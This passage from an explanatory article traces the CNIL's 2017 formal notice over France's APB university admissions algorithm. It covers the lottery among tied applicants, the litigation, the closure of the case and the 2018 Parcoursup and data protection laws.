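# The CNIL's 2017 formal notice over France's APB university admissions algorithm

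## How APB allocated university places, and the disputes before the notice

France allocated first-year places in higher education through an online platform, Admission Post-Bac (APB), until 2017. On 30 August 2017, the country's data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), ordered the Ministry of Higher Education to stop deciding admissions solely by algorithm and to tell applicants how the platform treated them. More than 864,000 people had registered on APB for that year's admissions, and 12,350 courses recruited through it. Both figures come from *Admission post-bac et accès à l’enseignement supérieur* (2017), a report by France's court of auditors, the Cour des comptes. Its staff examined part of APB's source code and interviewed the people who ran the platform.

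The CNIL is an independent authority that enforces the French Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978 (the 1978 Act). Its president can issue a formal notice (*mise en demeure*), which is not a penalty but an order to end stated breaches by a deadline. The CNIL closes the case if the organisation complies; otherwise, a rapporteur may ask the CNIL's sanctions committee to impose a penalty. The APB notice, *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017), set out both outcomes. Notices are much more common than sanctions. The CNIL's annual report, *Bilan d'activité 2016*, lists 430 inspections, 82 formal notices and 13 sanctions for 2016.

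### From Toulouse to the whole country

APB started in 2003 and went national in 2009, according to the news agency AFP, in *Etudes supérieures* (2017). The Cour des comptes traced the project to a service at the Institut national polytechnique de Toulouse that already ran the entrance competitions for a group of engineering schools. In 2003, at the ministry's request, the service adapted its software to handle admission to the *classes préparatoires*, the two-year courses that prepare students for France's elite schools. The Nantes education district asked for a version covering every local course, other districts followed, and the ministry took over the project in 2007.

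APB replaced various separate admissions procedures. Applicants to the *classes préparatoires*, for example, had previously named three schools, and a paper file went from the first to the second to the third, so a badly judged first choice could seriously harm their chances. On APB they could list up to 24 choices, and no institution could see how they had ranked them.

A ministerial order authorised APB to process personal data only on 8 April 2011, more than two years after the national launch. The ministry and the Toulouse institute did not sign their first agreement on running the platform until March 2015. Before and after that agreement, officials in Paris changed the rules by telephone and email, and the auditors found no document that described the whole system.

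### How APB ranked applicants

APB needed a ranked list of applicants for every course, and where the list came from depended on the type of course.

Selective courses assessed their own applicants. These courses included the *classes préparatoires*, technical institutes, many specialised schools and a minority of university degrees. Their staff could use an optional APB module that scored applicants on criteria chosen from a fixed list, using inputs such as school marks, CVs and interview results. Some courses also used spreadsheets to filter applications. Staff on one course told the Cour des comptes that they used a set of criteria to cut 8,000 applications to 2,000, and read only those 2,000 to fill 168 places. Few selective courses published their criteria.

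Most university degree courses were non-selective, and universities could not rank applicants for them on merit. Article L. 612-3 of the Education Code, which dated from 1984, opened university to everyone who had passed the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving examination, and ruled out selection. When a course had too few places, the rector (the head of the education district) was to assign them according to the applicant's home, family situation and stated preferences, under rules that the minister would set. No minister had set these rules, so when APB absorbed the universities in 2009, the ministry added an algorithm that automatically ranked the applicants to each non-selective course. The ranking affected admission only when a course was oversubscribed.

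The CNIL listed the three criteria in two different orders. Its summary of the facts follows the wording of the Code: home, family situation, preferences. Its legal findings put them in decreasing order of importance, as home district, order of preferences, then family situation. The order of importance is the one that matches the ministry's circular of 24 April 2017, which the Cour des comptes reproduced. For the 2017 admissions the algorithm worked like this:

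1. Applicants who lived in the university's district, or had passed the *baccalauréat* there, came ahead of everyone else.
2. Among them, the higher an applicant had placed the course among their non-selective choices, the better their rank.
3. If applicants were still level, the course's position among all their choices, selective ones included, separated them.
4. If that failed, applicants with a spouse, partner or dependants came first.
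5. If a tied group was still too big for the places left, the algorithm drew lots.

Applicants from other districts went through the same steps, but only after all the local ones.

Suppose a sports science course has 200 places. All 150 local applicants who put it first get in. Another 120 local applicants put it second, and nothing in their family situation separates them, so the algorithm gives each a random number and uses it to fill the remaining 50 places. Assuming that none of them gets a course they like better, each has a chance of 50 in 120, or about 42%. Their school marks play no part. Someone from another district has no chance, even if they put the course first.

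Until 2016, pupils of French schools abroad outranked local applicants at any university they chose, for up to a tenth of the places, and students who wanted to change course ranked below new school-leavers. Neither rule had a basis in the Code. The Code did require family situation to be considered, but the auditors' description of the 2016 program, drawn from its source code, includes no step for it. The April 2017 circular corrected all three problems, three months after that year's applications had opened.

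### How APB made its offers

Once every course had its list, a separate program, the allocation algorithm, matched those lists with the applicants' own. It used a version of deferred acceptance, a method that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each course provisionally offered its places to the applicants at the top of its list. Applicants with several provisional offers kept the one they had ranked highest and released the others, and the courses offered the released places to the next applicants on their lists. The program repeated this until the offers stopped changing. Each applicant saw only the final offer, which was the best that their own ranking and the courses' rankings allowed.

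APB ran three rounds, on 8 June, 23 June and 14 July in 2016, with at most one offer per applicant in each. An offer cancelled everything the applicant had ranked lower. They then had five days to choose an answer:

- "Yes" took the place for good, and was the only way to accept a first choice.
- "Yes, but" held the place while the applicant waited for something higher on their list.
- "No, but" gave the place up and kept the applicant waiting for the higher choices.
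- Withdrawal ended the application.

In the last round applicants had to accept or withdraw, and APB treated silence as withdrawal. In 2016 it removed 23,736 people for not responding. APB made most of its offers in the first round: 583,645 in 2015, compared with 16,001 in the second and 11,891 in the third. A supplementary procedure, which ran into September and did not use the allocation algorithm, let people apply for the remaining places.

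The allocation algorithm matched applicants to places well. In the Toulouse team's simulation on 2016 data, which the Cour des comptes published, 148,000 applicants received no first-round offer with the algorithm, compared with 300,000 without it.

Deferred acceptance rewards honesty as long as courses rank applicants without regard to the order of their choices. APB hid that order from selective courses, but its ranking algorithm used it for non-selective ones. An applicant who put five *classes préparatoires* first and a popular law degree sixth, as a safety net, could be rejected by all five and then find the law degree already filled by local applicants who had put it first. The ministry's 2017 guide told applicants to rank "without self-censorship", while warning elsewhere that an oversubscribed degree might need to come first. Families who understood the warning had an advantage over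 those who had read only the advice against self-censorship.

### The fight over the source code

In December 2015 the minister promised to reveal "the APB algorithm". In spring 2016 Droits des lycéens, an association of school pupils, asked for the source code of the ranking algorithm and got no answer. On 1 June the ministry instead published two explanatory documents, which the Cour des comptes judged incomplete and wrong. The association took its request to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs, the body that gives opinions on access to official documents. On 23 June 2016 the commission found that the code was an administrative document and that the ministry could be asked to hand it over. In September the ministry sent a printed extract that lacked the main variables and could not have been run.

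Parliament was meanwhile debating the Digital Republic bill, and the government had cited APB in the bill's explanatory statement as an example of code the public should be able to see. The Act of 7 October 2016 allowed people to request public bodies' source code. It also required those bodies to tell people when an individual decision rested on an algorithm, and to explain the rules to anyone who asked. In November the CNIL received a complaint about APB. The ministry then asked Etalab, the state's open-data office, how to publish the code. According to the law firm Alain Bensoussan Avocats (2018), Etalab reported in April 2017 that APB was an inherited system that nobody had designed to be open, and that the data needed anonymising first. Etalab recommended releasing the part of the code containing the two algorithms.

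### How many people the lottery affected

The education inspectorate gave the first careful count in a January 2016 report, which the Cour des comptes summarised. In 2015, 113,576 final-year pupils had made a degree course in their own district their first choice. APB drew lots among about 40,000 of them, and 3,187 lost, nearly half of those in sports science. Most of those who lost got another course on their list, but around 700 were left without a place because of the draw.

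According to the press figures that the auditors relied on for 2017, 92 degree courses used lotteries, and 2,465 people lost their local first choice as a result. APB had marked 55 of those courses with a green dot to show that they had room for everyone. Since 2016, applicants from the general *baccalauréat* had been required to list at least one green-dot course, which had helped to fill these courses.

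On 14 July 2017 more than 86,000 applicants had no offer, a figure that made the news that summer. In August, Mediapart's *Accès à l'université* (2017) reported that thousands still had no place and suggested that they could go to court en masse. The lottery was not to blame for most of this. Of the 65,000 still registered without an offer on the last day of the main procedure, 26,651 had applied only to selective courses, where the institutions themselves had rejected them. By 28 September the ministry's count had fallen to 3,729, but it covered only new school-leavers who had tried the supplementary procedure and omitted students changing course and anyone who had given up.

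The lottery hurt few people relative to the size of the system, but it was very hard to defend to them, and they had a good legal argument.

### The lottery in court

The Code named three criteria, which did not include chance, and left the detail to ministerial rules that did not exist. On 16 June 2016 the administrative court in Bordeaux accepted this argument against the draw in the case of an applicant whom it had kept out of sports science. The rector had pointed to the APB applicants' guide, which the court dismissed as an information brochure with no legal force. The ministry appealed, but other courts ruled the same way as Bordeaux.

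In late 2016 officials drafted the missing rules, including the lottery, for a consultative council to examine in January 2017, but the minister had them taken off the agenda. The ministry instead put their content in a circular dated 24 April 2017, signed by an acting director-general and published between the two rounds of the presidential election. Associations immediately challenged it. In June an urgent-applications judge at the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, refused to suspend the circular, finding no urgency and a public interest in keeping the rules stable during admissions. But on 21 September the Bordeaux court held that a circular was not enough to make the lottery lawful, and ordered the city's university to enrol three sports science applicants who had lost the 2017 draw.

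The circular was annulled before the end of 2017, apparently by the Conseil d'État's decision no. 410561 of 22 December. The Ministère de l'Éducation nationale (2018) recorded the annulment in a legal newsletter the following March, and the Conseil constitutionnel's *Dossier documentaire, Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) lists the decision alongside the CNIL's notice. By the time of the annulment, the 2017 admissions were over and the government had already promised to drop the lottery for 2018.

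### The auditors' verdict

The Cour des comptes adopted its report on 17 October 2017, seven weeks after the CNIL's notice, though it had done most of the investigating in 2016. The auditors judged the software less harshly than the public did. APB at least applied the same rules to everybody, whereas many universities had previously enrolled whoever arrived first. In 2006, before APB, the auditors had estimated that 27% of enrolments in the Paris region bypassed the official procedure.

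The auditors criticized the ministry for writing its own admissions policy into the ranking algorithm, departing from the Education Code until 2017, and withholding criteria from the public that the auditors then found in the source code. Nobody had ever audited the program. The auditors wanted Parliament to set the criteria and a single state body to run the platform. They also wanted the platform to have a proper legal basis, the public to have secure access to the source code, and the ranking to stop taking into account the order of an applicant's choices.

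In her published reply, the higher education minister accepted that the legal framework needed rewriting but defended the lottery, arguing that Article L. 612-3 limited the criteria so tightly that it left no other way to separate tied applicants. The auditors partly agreed, writing that the legislators of 1984 had probably never imagined that banning selection would lead to drawing lots, and by 2016 the number of people passing the *baccalauréat* each year was 2.6 times the 1984 figure.

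## What the CNIL found and ordered, and how the case was closed

The complaint that started the case reached the CNIL on 25 November 2016. The CNIL did not name the complainant in its notice but summarised two allegations: that APB broke article 10 of the 1978 Act, which restricts decisions taken by machine, and that the website failed to tell applicants about their rights. On 17 March 2017 the CNIL's president, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, ordered an inspection. Her staff carried it out on 21 and 22 March at the Institut national polytechnique de Toulouse, which ran the platform for the ministry, and she signed the formal notice on 30 August.

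In March 2011 the CNIL had already given an opinion on the draft ministerial order that authorised APB. Article 1 of the order gave the platform three purposes: collecting and processing applicants' choices, printing paper files for some courses, and producing statistics. It did not disclose that a program ranked university applicants and drew lots among them.

The notice appeared on Légifrance, the state's legal website, on 28 September 2017. The president issued 79 formal notices that year and made only three public, according to the CNIL's *Rapport d'activité 2017* (2018). The other two concerned connected toys and WhatsApp.

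Politicians sometimes date the decision to 25 September instead, as in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of Parliament. That date does not appear in the notice. The president could issue a notice alone but needed the agreement of the CNIL's bureau (herself and two vice-presidents) to publish it, so 25 September may be the day the bureau agreed. This is a guess, but it would fit with publication three days later.

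### Article 10: decisions taken solely by algorithm

Article 10, as it stood in 2017, barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated personality assessment. It also barred any other decision with legal effects on a person from resting solely on automated processing meant to define that person's profile or assess aspects of their personality. This second rule exempted contract decisions, provided the person had been able to put their case, and decisions that gave people what they had asked for. An applicant who got the course they wanted therefore had no grievance under article 10, even if the process was fully automated.

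The CNIL therefore had to show that the ministry was refusing people by machine. Its argument had four premises:

1. APB's ranking algorithm built a profile of each applicant from their education district, the order of their choices and their family situation.
2. The result had legal effects, because an applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low for a non-selective course had no other way into it.
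3. The universities could not change the result, since APB sent out offers automatically on the basis of the ranking.
4. When applicants complained, nobody re-examined their cases.

From these the CNIL concluded that APB allocated places on non-selective courses by entirely automated processing, without any human intervention.

The first premise is the weakest, and the CNIL asserted it without much argument. Most people would expect a "profile" to contain more than administrative facts such as a district, a list of choices and a marital status. A random number decided between tied applicants, and it held no information about them. In the CNIL's favour, article 10 listed defining a profile separately from assessing someone's personality, so a profile did not have to involve judging character.

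The second premise is much stronger. An oversubscribed course had no places left to offer in the supplementary procedure, so a low rank was final unless the applicant went to court.

The evidence for the third came from the inspection, which found that universities had no control over the final ranking for their non-selective courses, even though APB gave them access to every applicant's full file, including marks.

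On the fourth point, the CNIL relied on the ministry's replies to applicants who contested their results. The ministry told them that the course had more applicants than places and that, under the criteria in article L. 612-3 of the Education Code, it had not been able to grant their choice. The ministry did not consider anything they had written about their own circumstances.

At a hearing on 16 November 2017, Cédric Villani, a mathematician and MP, asked the CNIL how much human intervention would have been enough. He pointed out that humans had intervened in APB in many ways and had caused some of its worst faults, and he said that programmers make the decisions, not algorithms. The hearing was held by OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing science and technology. Its transcript, *Les algorithmes au service de l'action publique* (2017), is the best source on how people involved with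 APB understood the notice.

Victor Demiaux, an adviser to the CNIL's president, answered that the Act concerned each individual decision. People design the program and choose its criteria, but it might then produce results for hundreds of thousands of applicants without further human involvement. According to Demiaux, the Act required that people be able to ask a human to re-examine the decision about them and, if necessary, explain it.

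This standard is fairly undemanding, since the ministry would have needed staff to reopen only the files that applicants contested, not to read hundreds of thousands. It is also hard to find in the text of article 10, which mentioned a person's chance to put their case only in the exception for contracts. On a stricter reading, a decision made by a machine alone still counts as one even if an official reviews it afterwards.

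### Did APB only apply the law?

One objection is that Parliament had chosen the criteria. If the Education Code told the ministry to rank applicants by home, family situation and preferences, the program was only carrying out the Code, and a civil servant ranking them by hand would have had to produce the same list. Senator Ronan Le Gleut made a similar argument at the OPECST hearing. In his view, the software had perfectly applied a badly drafted law and so exposed the law's weaknesses, and people should blame the law.

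This defence fails because article 10 contained no exception for criteria set by statute. The article dealt with how decisions were made, and applying lawful criteria could still produce a solely automated decision. Demiaux told the hearing that the principle behind the article applied whether or not the algorithm worked well.

APB also did more than apply the law. Simon Chignard, of Etalab, gave the example of the word "home", which could mean the applicant's municipality, *département*, region or education district, the distance to the nearest university, or the journey time by public transport. The Code did not define the word, so somebody had to choose a meaning before the rule could be programmed. The choice of education district kept many pupils from the Paris suburbs out of universities in the city.

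The use of preferences to rank applicants was even more clearly a policy decision by officials. Bernard Koehret, who designed APB, told the hearing that the allocation algorithm already respected applicants' preferences by trying to give them their highest choice. The Code did not require the ranking algorithm to use them again. The ministry wanted it to, at the request of the university presidents' conference, although Koehret's team warned that this was a mistake. Officials justified the criterion, which penalised applicants for listing a popular degree too low, with a debatable reading of one word in the statute.

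The objection has some force as applied to the remedy, because a human reviewer could not have changed very much. In the sports science course described earlier, 120 tied applicants compete for 50 places and 70 lose the draw. If one of the 70 complains, a reviewer could check whether APB had the right district, order of choices and family situation, and an error in any of these might well change the result. The reviewer might also interpret "home" generously for someone living just across a district boundary. But if the record is correct and the applicant's circumstances are ordinary, the reviewer may not consider school marks and has no lawful reason to prefer this person to the other 119. Unless the university can find an extra seat, any place the reviewer awards has to be taken from another applicant.

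The ministry's lawyers saw the same problem. Natacha Chicot wrote in the editorial of the education ministry's *LIJ N° 201* (2018) that when applicants tied, strict application of the Code meant either admitting all of them, regardless of capacity and fire safety, or rejecting all of them and leaving thousands of places empty. A human official applying the Code would have faced the same choice.

Human judgement could make more difference in unusual cases. Staff of the education ombudsman told OPECST that several education districts had set up medical committees to give priority to some disabled applicants' choices, while other districts had none. The CNIL did not mention these committees in its notice. They suggest that individual review was feasible within APB, at least for small numbers, but would have varied across the country without common rules.

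### What the ministry failed to tell applicants

Two of the other breaches were of article 32, which set out what an organisation had to tell people when it collected their data, and article 39, which set out what it had to tell them if they asked.

Under article 32, anyone collecting personal data had to tell people who was responsible for the processing, what it was for, whether answers were compulsory, what happened if they did not answer, who would receive the data, what rights they had, how long the data would be kept, and whether any of it would leave the European Union. Any form used to collect the data had to state, on the form itself, who was responsible, the purpose, which answers were compulsory, and people's rights.

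APB's form collected data including applicants' nationality, marital status, parents' occupations and gross income, and number of brothers and sisters in higher education. The CNIL did not object to the amount of data collected. But the form did not state who was responsible for the data, why the ministry wanted it or what rights applicants had. The website's legal page did not mention that the data went to universities and other institutions. Selective courses received applicants' marks, and non-selective ones could open the entire file. The ministry had also broken its own rules, because article 5 of the 2011 order required a statement on the site about the collection and destination of the data.

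Article 39 gave people the right to obtain "information making it possible to know and contest the logic" of automated processing when a decision with legal effects was based on it. The only limit was that the answer must not infringe copyright. This right was broader than the protection in article 10 because it also covered decisions that were only partly automated.

In its replies to rejected applicants, the ministry did not mention that an algorithm had ranked them or explain how it worked. The CNIL listed the missing information: how the ministry had developed the algorithm, the constraints and needs it had set, the error rate, the applicant's score, and the scoring thresholds and what they meant. Parts of this list look as if the CNIL had a credit-scoring system in mind. APB sorted applicants by one criterion after another, and it is not clear what its "error rate" would be. Applicants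 who had lost a lottery would have found it more useful to know their rank, the size of the tied group and the number of places left.

Still, the lack of explanation left some pupils confused about why they had been rejected. Anthony Mascle, of the student federation FAGE, told OPECST that pupils who received their sixth choice wanted to know why they had missed out on their first five, particularly when classmates with lower marks had got in. Chignard had seen pupils complain online that APB had kept them out of a *classe préparatoire*, when in fact the teachers there had rejected them. People could not contest the logic of a decision without knowing whether a program or a teacher had made it.

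### The missing clause in the Toulouse contract

The fourth breach was of Article 35, which covered organisations that hand personal data to a contractor. The contract had to set out the contractor's duties on security and confidentiality, and state that the contractor could act only on the organisation's instructions. The ministry's March 2015 agreement with the Toulouse institute did neither.

The breach lay entirely in the contract, and the CNIL did not report a leak or any weakness in APB's security. The missing clause mattered more than usual because of how the platform had developed. Koehret told OPECST that until 2007 he had acted as both client and contractor for the project. His team had generally devised the solutions and the ministry had accepted them. Had a clause required the institute to act only on instructions, the ministry would have had to give some, preferably in writing.

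### The orders

The CNIL gave the ministry three months from the date it received the notice to:

- stop taking decisions with legal effects solely by automated profiling, and in particular provide for human intervention that could take account of what people had to say;
- put the required information on every form that collected data, and name the recipients on the website's legal page;
- set up an effective procedure for access requests, so that applicants could learn and contest the logic of APB;
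- add a clause on security and confidentiality to the agreement with the Toulouse institute;
- prove to the CNIL, within the same three months, that it had done all this.

Three months was the longest initial deadline the CNIL could set, and it could extend that deadline once. The orders applied only to the future and did not reopen any of the 2017 refusals. Their only direct benefit to someone who had lost a place that summer was a better chance of finding out why.

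### What the CNIL left alone

The article 10 finding covered only non-selective courses, unlike the findings on information and on the contract. The CNIL described the module that helped selective courses score their applicants but made no finding about it, even though some of these courses used spreadsheets to reject most applicants before anyone read a file. Later descriptions tend to omit the distinction between selective and non-selective courses. For example, the Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) calls APB as a whole an "entirely automated" procedure.

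The CNIL did not ban algorithms from university admissions. The ministry could have kept both of APB's programs, provided that a person could review contested results and applicants were informed about the process. Koehret likewise told OPECST that the CNIL had found fault with the procedure but had not questioned the APB algorithm.

The CNIL also did not rule on whether the lottery was lawful, which was a question for the administrative courts. It mentioned the random numbers when describing how APB worked, but none of its orders refers to the lottery. In December 2017 the Conseil d'État annulled the ministry's circular but accepted that the minister could use a lottery to separate tied applicants, as long as it affected only a limited number of them.

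### The minister's response

Frédérique Vidal, the higher education minister, gave a different account on the day of publication. At her press conference for the new academic year, AFP reported, she said that the CNIL had confirmed what everyone already knew about the lottery. She said that ending it had been the government's choice and was "now a legal obligation", to be met within three months. Her account of the notice was wrong but politically convenient, because the government wanted to end the lottery and could now say that the law required it.

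Vidal also said that Parliament would have to change the law and that the ministry would need a new platform. She could not say when it would open. APB had normally opened on 20 January, so there was very little time. She warned that not everything would be ready for the 2018 intake and said that ending the lottery was the priority.

Reform was already under way by then. Working groups had been discussing entry to higher education since mid-July, about six weeks before Falque-Pierrotin signed the notice. Their proposals were due on 19 October and the government's plan in early November. They were also discussing matters on which the CNIL had expressed no view. About 60% of students were repeating their first year, changing course or dropping out, and Vidal wanted to reduce that share. The university presidents wanted binding entry requirements for degree courses, while Unef, one of the two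 main student unions, rejected any requirement beyond the *baccalauréat*. It is less clear whether the government had decided before the notice to scrap the APB platform itself. AFP reported that APB would "indeed" be replaced, which suggests that people already expected it.

Chicot's editorial the following March gave the CNIL a larger role. She wrote that the notice had exposed APB's limits and made an overhaul compulsory, and that the ministry had hardly any alternative. But she was defending a rushed reform, and the orders required less than an overhaul. Vincent Iehlé, an economist at the University of Rouen, told OPECST that the ministry had perhaps been overzealous. It planned to stop applicants from ranking their choices, which would also remove the allocation algorithm, and he thought the CNIL had not asked for this.

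### The closure

Brigitte Plateau, the ministry's director-general for higher education, described the new system at the same hearing on 16 November, before Parliament had passed the law. Universities would rank the applicants to their oversubscribed courses themselves, and rectors would deal by hand with people left without a place. Applicants would enter their choices between late January and March, and the first offers would go out in May.

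That same day the Conseil d'État gave the government its opinion on the bill. It was worried about the timetable. Chicot's editorial quotes its list of what the ministry still had to put in place by mid-March 2018, which included compliance with data protection law.

The CNIL closed the case on 22 January 2018. Its *Bilan d'activité 2018* records the closure in one line of its calendar, without giving reasons. Since compliance was the condition for closing the case, the CNIL must have been satisfied on every point.

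This is easy to accept for the smaller orders, because the CNIL could read a form, a legal page and a contract clause and see whether they were in order. It is harder to accept for Article 10, because Parcoursup, the platform that replaced APB, had opened only a week earlier. No university had ranked anyone on it and the first offers were four months away, so there were no decisions to examine and no complaints to show whether anyone would review those decisions. The ministry had literally complied, since APB was no longer being used to make decisions, but the CNIL can only have judged the new platform on its design and the ministry's commitments. The law that gave Parcoursup its legal basis followed on 8 March, more than six weeks after the case was closed.

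## The 2018 laws on Parcoursup and on automated public decisions

Parliament passed two laws in 2018 that bear on the CNIL's notice. The ORE Act of 8 March, on student guidance and success, changed who ranks university applicants. The Data Protection Act of 20 June changed the general rule on automated decisions by public bodies. People often confuse the two laws, partly because Parliament argued about Parcoursup while debating both. Both also need to be read alongside a disclosure duty dating from 2016.

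### The 2016 duty to disclose algorithms

The Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 added articles L. 311-3-1 and L. 312-1-3 to the code on relations between the public and the administration. The first requires public bodies to tell people about an algorithm behind a decision and to explain its rules on request. The second requires public bodies with more than fifty staff to publish the rules of their main algorithms online.

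A decree of 14 March 2017 set out what a person can ask for:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- which data it used, and where they came from;
- the parameters and any weights, as applied to that person;
- the operations it carried out.

The decree applied from 1 September 2017 (Bernalicis, Autain and colleagues, 2018, *Amendement n° CL45*), two days after the CNIL's president signed the APB notice. For someone who had lost a draw for sports science, the list would have covered the district, choices and family situation that APB had on record, the order in which it used them, and the random number.

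The government had designed these rules with APB in mind. *Transparence de Parcoursup* (2018), an article on the technology news site Next INpact, quotes questions from the bill's impact study about how large a role the lottery played and whether people could cheat the system.

The duty covers more decisions than article 10 of the 1978 Act did, because it applies even when an algorithm only helped a human decide. It does not require public bodies to disclose defence secrets or other secrets protected by law. Many public bodies were reluctant to comply, according to a March 2018 report by the law committee of the Sénat, the upper house of Parliament.

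### The ORE Act and how Parcoursup works

The notice was only one reason for the ORE Act. Gabriel Attal (2017) presented the bill to the Assemblée nationale in *Rapport n° 446* and gave three main grounds for it: the lottery, the failure rate and the growing number of students. Only 27% of students finished a degree in three years, and he expected 33,000 more new students in 2018 than in 2017. He cited the CNIL in support of complaints about APB, including that it "dehumanised" the handling of applications.

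The timetable was so tight that the ministry started without the law. A temporary order of 19 January 2018 let Parcoursup collect and store applicants' choices, and a permanent one followed on 28 March. For a university degree course, the new procedure works like this:

1. Applicants list up to ten choices, without ranking them.
2. If a course has more applicants than places, its application review committee (the teaching staff who examine the files) sets criteria, ranks the applicants and proposes answers to the head of the institution.
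3. Parcoursup's national software turns that ranking into a "call order". It adjusts the ranking to meet a minimum share of scholarship holders and a maximum share of applicants from outside the district, both set by the rector.
4. Offers go out in that order. When someone declines, the place passes to the next person, and applicants can watch their position on each waiting list change.
5. A supplementary phase lets people apply for the places left over.

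Non-selective courses still cannot reject anyone outright. They can accept applicants, accept them on condition that they take extra teaching, or put them on the waiting list, which may amount to a rejection if the course is oversubscribed.

The ORE Act also replaced the old criteria of home, family situation and preferences. Universities now consider how well an applicant's plans, previous studies and skills fit the course. In the sports science example, the committee would compare the 120 tied applicants on their records instead of having APB draw lots. Applicants from other districts would also have a chance, subject to the rector's cap. Nobody could lose a place for listing the course too low, since Parcoursup does not ask applicants to rank their choices.

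APB's allocation algorithm needed only a few seconds to match applicants with courses because it had everyone's preferences. Parcoursup takes longer because it lacks this information and has to wait for people to turn offers down.

Applicants can ask the rector to re-examine their case on grounds of health, disability, elite sport or family responsibilities, and the rector can also step in for those who have no offer. The Conseil constitutionnel's commentary cites this as a reason the national procedure, unlike APB's, is not entirely automated. The rector's role is also the part of the new system closest to the human intervention the CNIL had ordered. The committees go further than the order, which did not require people to rank every applicant.

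The government linked the committees to the notice in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 9* (2018), where it wrote that, following the CNIL's decision on APB, it had designed the ORE Act to require human intervention in handling applications. This is good evidence that the notice influenced the law, although the government wrote it in April, after the Act had passed, when it needed to persuade MPs that Parcoursup was not a "new APB". University presidents had wanted entry requirements anyway, and a person would have to assess any that involved an applicant's motivation.

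### What Parcoursup publishes, and the secrecy clause

The ORE Act requires the ministry to supply a summary of the specification and the algorithm along with the national platform's source code when somebody requests the code. Next INpact credits this provision to Cédric Villani, the mathematician and MP who had questioned the CNIL at the OPECST hearing. The ministry published the information on 21 May 2018, a big improvement on the printed extract that Droits des lycéens had received in 2016.

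Publishing the code was also less useful for Parcoursup than it would have been for APB. The national software no longer ranks applicants, so its code does not show why a committee put one person above another. Senator Jacques Grosperrin, who reported on the bill for the Sénat's culture committee, predicted that the published code would be of very limited interest. He thought the question now concerned the "local algorithms", the formulas or spreadsheets that committees use to pre-rank applicants.

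The ministry supplies a spreadsheet for this purpose, though universities may use other software or none. Committees give weights to school marks and to the assessment written by the applicant's school. They must also enter a mark based on reading the file, and they can add or raise marks by hand if they leave a short comment explaining the change. Half of all courses used the tool in 2019, according to Parcoursup's ethics and scientific committee, by then chaired by Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, the former head of the CNIL. A formula that turns marks into a ranking is an algorithm, whatever program runs it, but the ethics committee disliked the term "local algorithms" because, in its view, the spreadsheet only sets the order in which teachers examine files and helps them deliberate. That order could matter a great deal if the teachers run out of time.

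On 7 February 2018, during the Sénat's debate on the ORE bill, the government introduced an amendment to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. Universities have to tell applicants that they can ask for the criteria and methods used to examine their application, and for the educational reasons behind the decision. Once a university has told them this, the law treats both 2016 duties as met. Applicants have one month after a refusal to make the request.

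The government relied on a February 2016 decision in which the Conseil d'État had protected the deliberations of examination juries, including papers that a jury prepares beforehand. Frédérique Vidal, the higher education minister, told senators that the amendment "simply" let applicants learn the reasons for a decision while keeping deliberations secret. Grosperrin had tabled an amendment requiring universities to disclose the main features of local algorithms. Vidal persuaded him to withdraw it by wrongly saying that hers already met his concern. The members of both houses who settled the final text on 13 February did not discuss the clause, judging by the published record that Next INpact consulted.

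The clause gave applicants a right to obtain information, which implies that universities had to supply it, and the Conseil d'État later treated it as a real right of access. Next INpact therefore went too far in concluding that universities would only have to tell applicants about their right to ask and could then ignore the requests. Transparency was still substantially reduced, because applicants could no longer count on seeing the weights in a formula, universities did not have to publish anything about it, and nobody was entitled to see it before choosing where to apply.

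The Conseil constitutionnel observed that, by setting aside the duties that apply to algorithms, the clause implied that committees were allowed to use algorithms. No other provision stated that they could.

### How the June Act rewrote article 10

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applied from 25 May 2018, and France had to bring the 1978 Act into line with it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

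Article 21 of the Data Protection Act of 20 June 2018 rewrote article 10 of the 1978 Act and broadened its basic ban. The old article covered only processing that profiled people or assessed their personality, a limit that the Sénat's law committee thought the CNIL had ignored in the APB notice. The new ban covers all automated processing of personal data, so this weakness in the CNIL's case would no longer matter.

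But article 21 also used the third GDPR exception to allow what the old article had forbidden. French public bodies may now take individual decisions solely by algorithm, on these conditions:

- The decision states that it rests on an algorithm, and is void if it does not.
- The public body gives the person the algorithm's rules and main features on request, and can explain in detail, in a form they can understand, how it applied them in their case.
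- The algorithm does not use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation.
- The person can appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.
- The public body keeps control of the algorithm and of any changes to it.

The Sénat had wanted a much stricter rule. In March its law committee adopted a new version of the article, written by Sophie Joissains, the centrist senator in charge of the bill. *Amendement n° COM-60* (2018) limited fully automated decisions to cases where the algorithm strictly applied legal rules to facts established in some other way. Under this version, a computer could work out someone's income tax, or turn away a candidate who had already sat a competitive examination the maximum number of times, but could not take a decision that called for judgement.

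Her committee acknowledged that algorithms apply the law uniformly and protect people from officials' mistakes and favouritism. It quoted Roger-François Gauthier, an education specialist who credited APB with ending a "mafia-like" system of favours. But it also used APB as its example of how a program can replace the law. Officials had ranked applicants by criteria that had a fragile legal basis and that no regulation had set out, and had then used the algorithm to hide their own choices.

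The final law omitted the strict rule but kept two of the committee's other safeguards. A decision is void if it does not mention the algorithm, and an appeal cannot be decided by algorithm alone. Nicole Belloubet, the justice minister, presented both safeguards as concessions in the Sénat's debate of 19 April 2018.

### The quarrel over local algorithms

Joissains's amendment also deleted the secrecy clause from the ORE Act. Her committee worried that, under the two laws together, a university could use a spreadsheet to reject applicants with no human involvement and never disclose the formula. The new bill would let public bodies make decisions solely by algorithm if they met the 2016 duty to explain the algorithm, and the ORE Act treated universities as having met that duty once they had told applicants what they could ask for. Joissains argued that there was no deliberation to keep secret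 if no one had examined a file.

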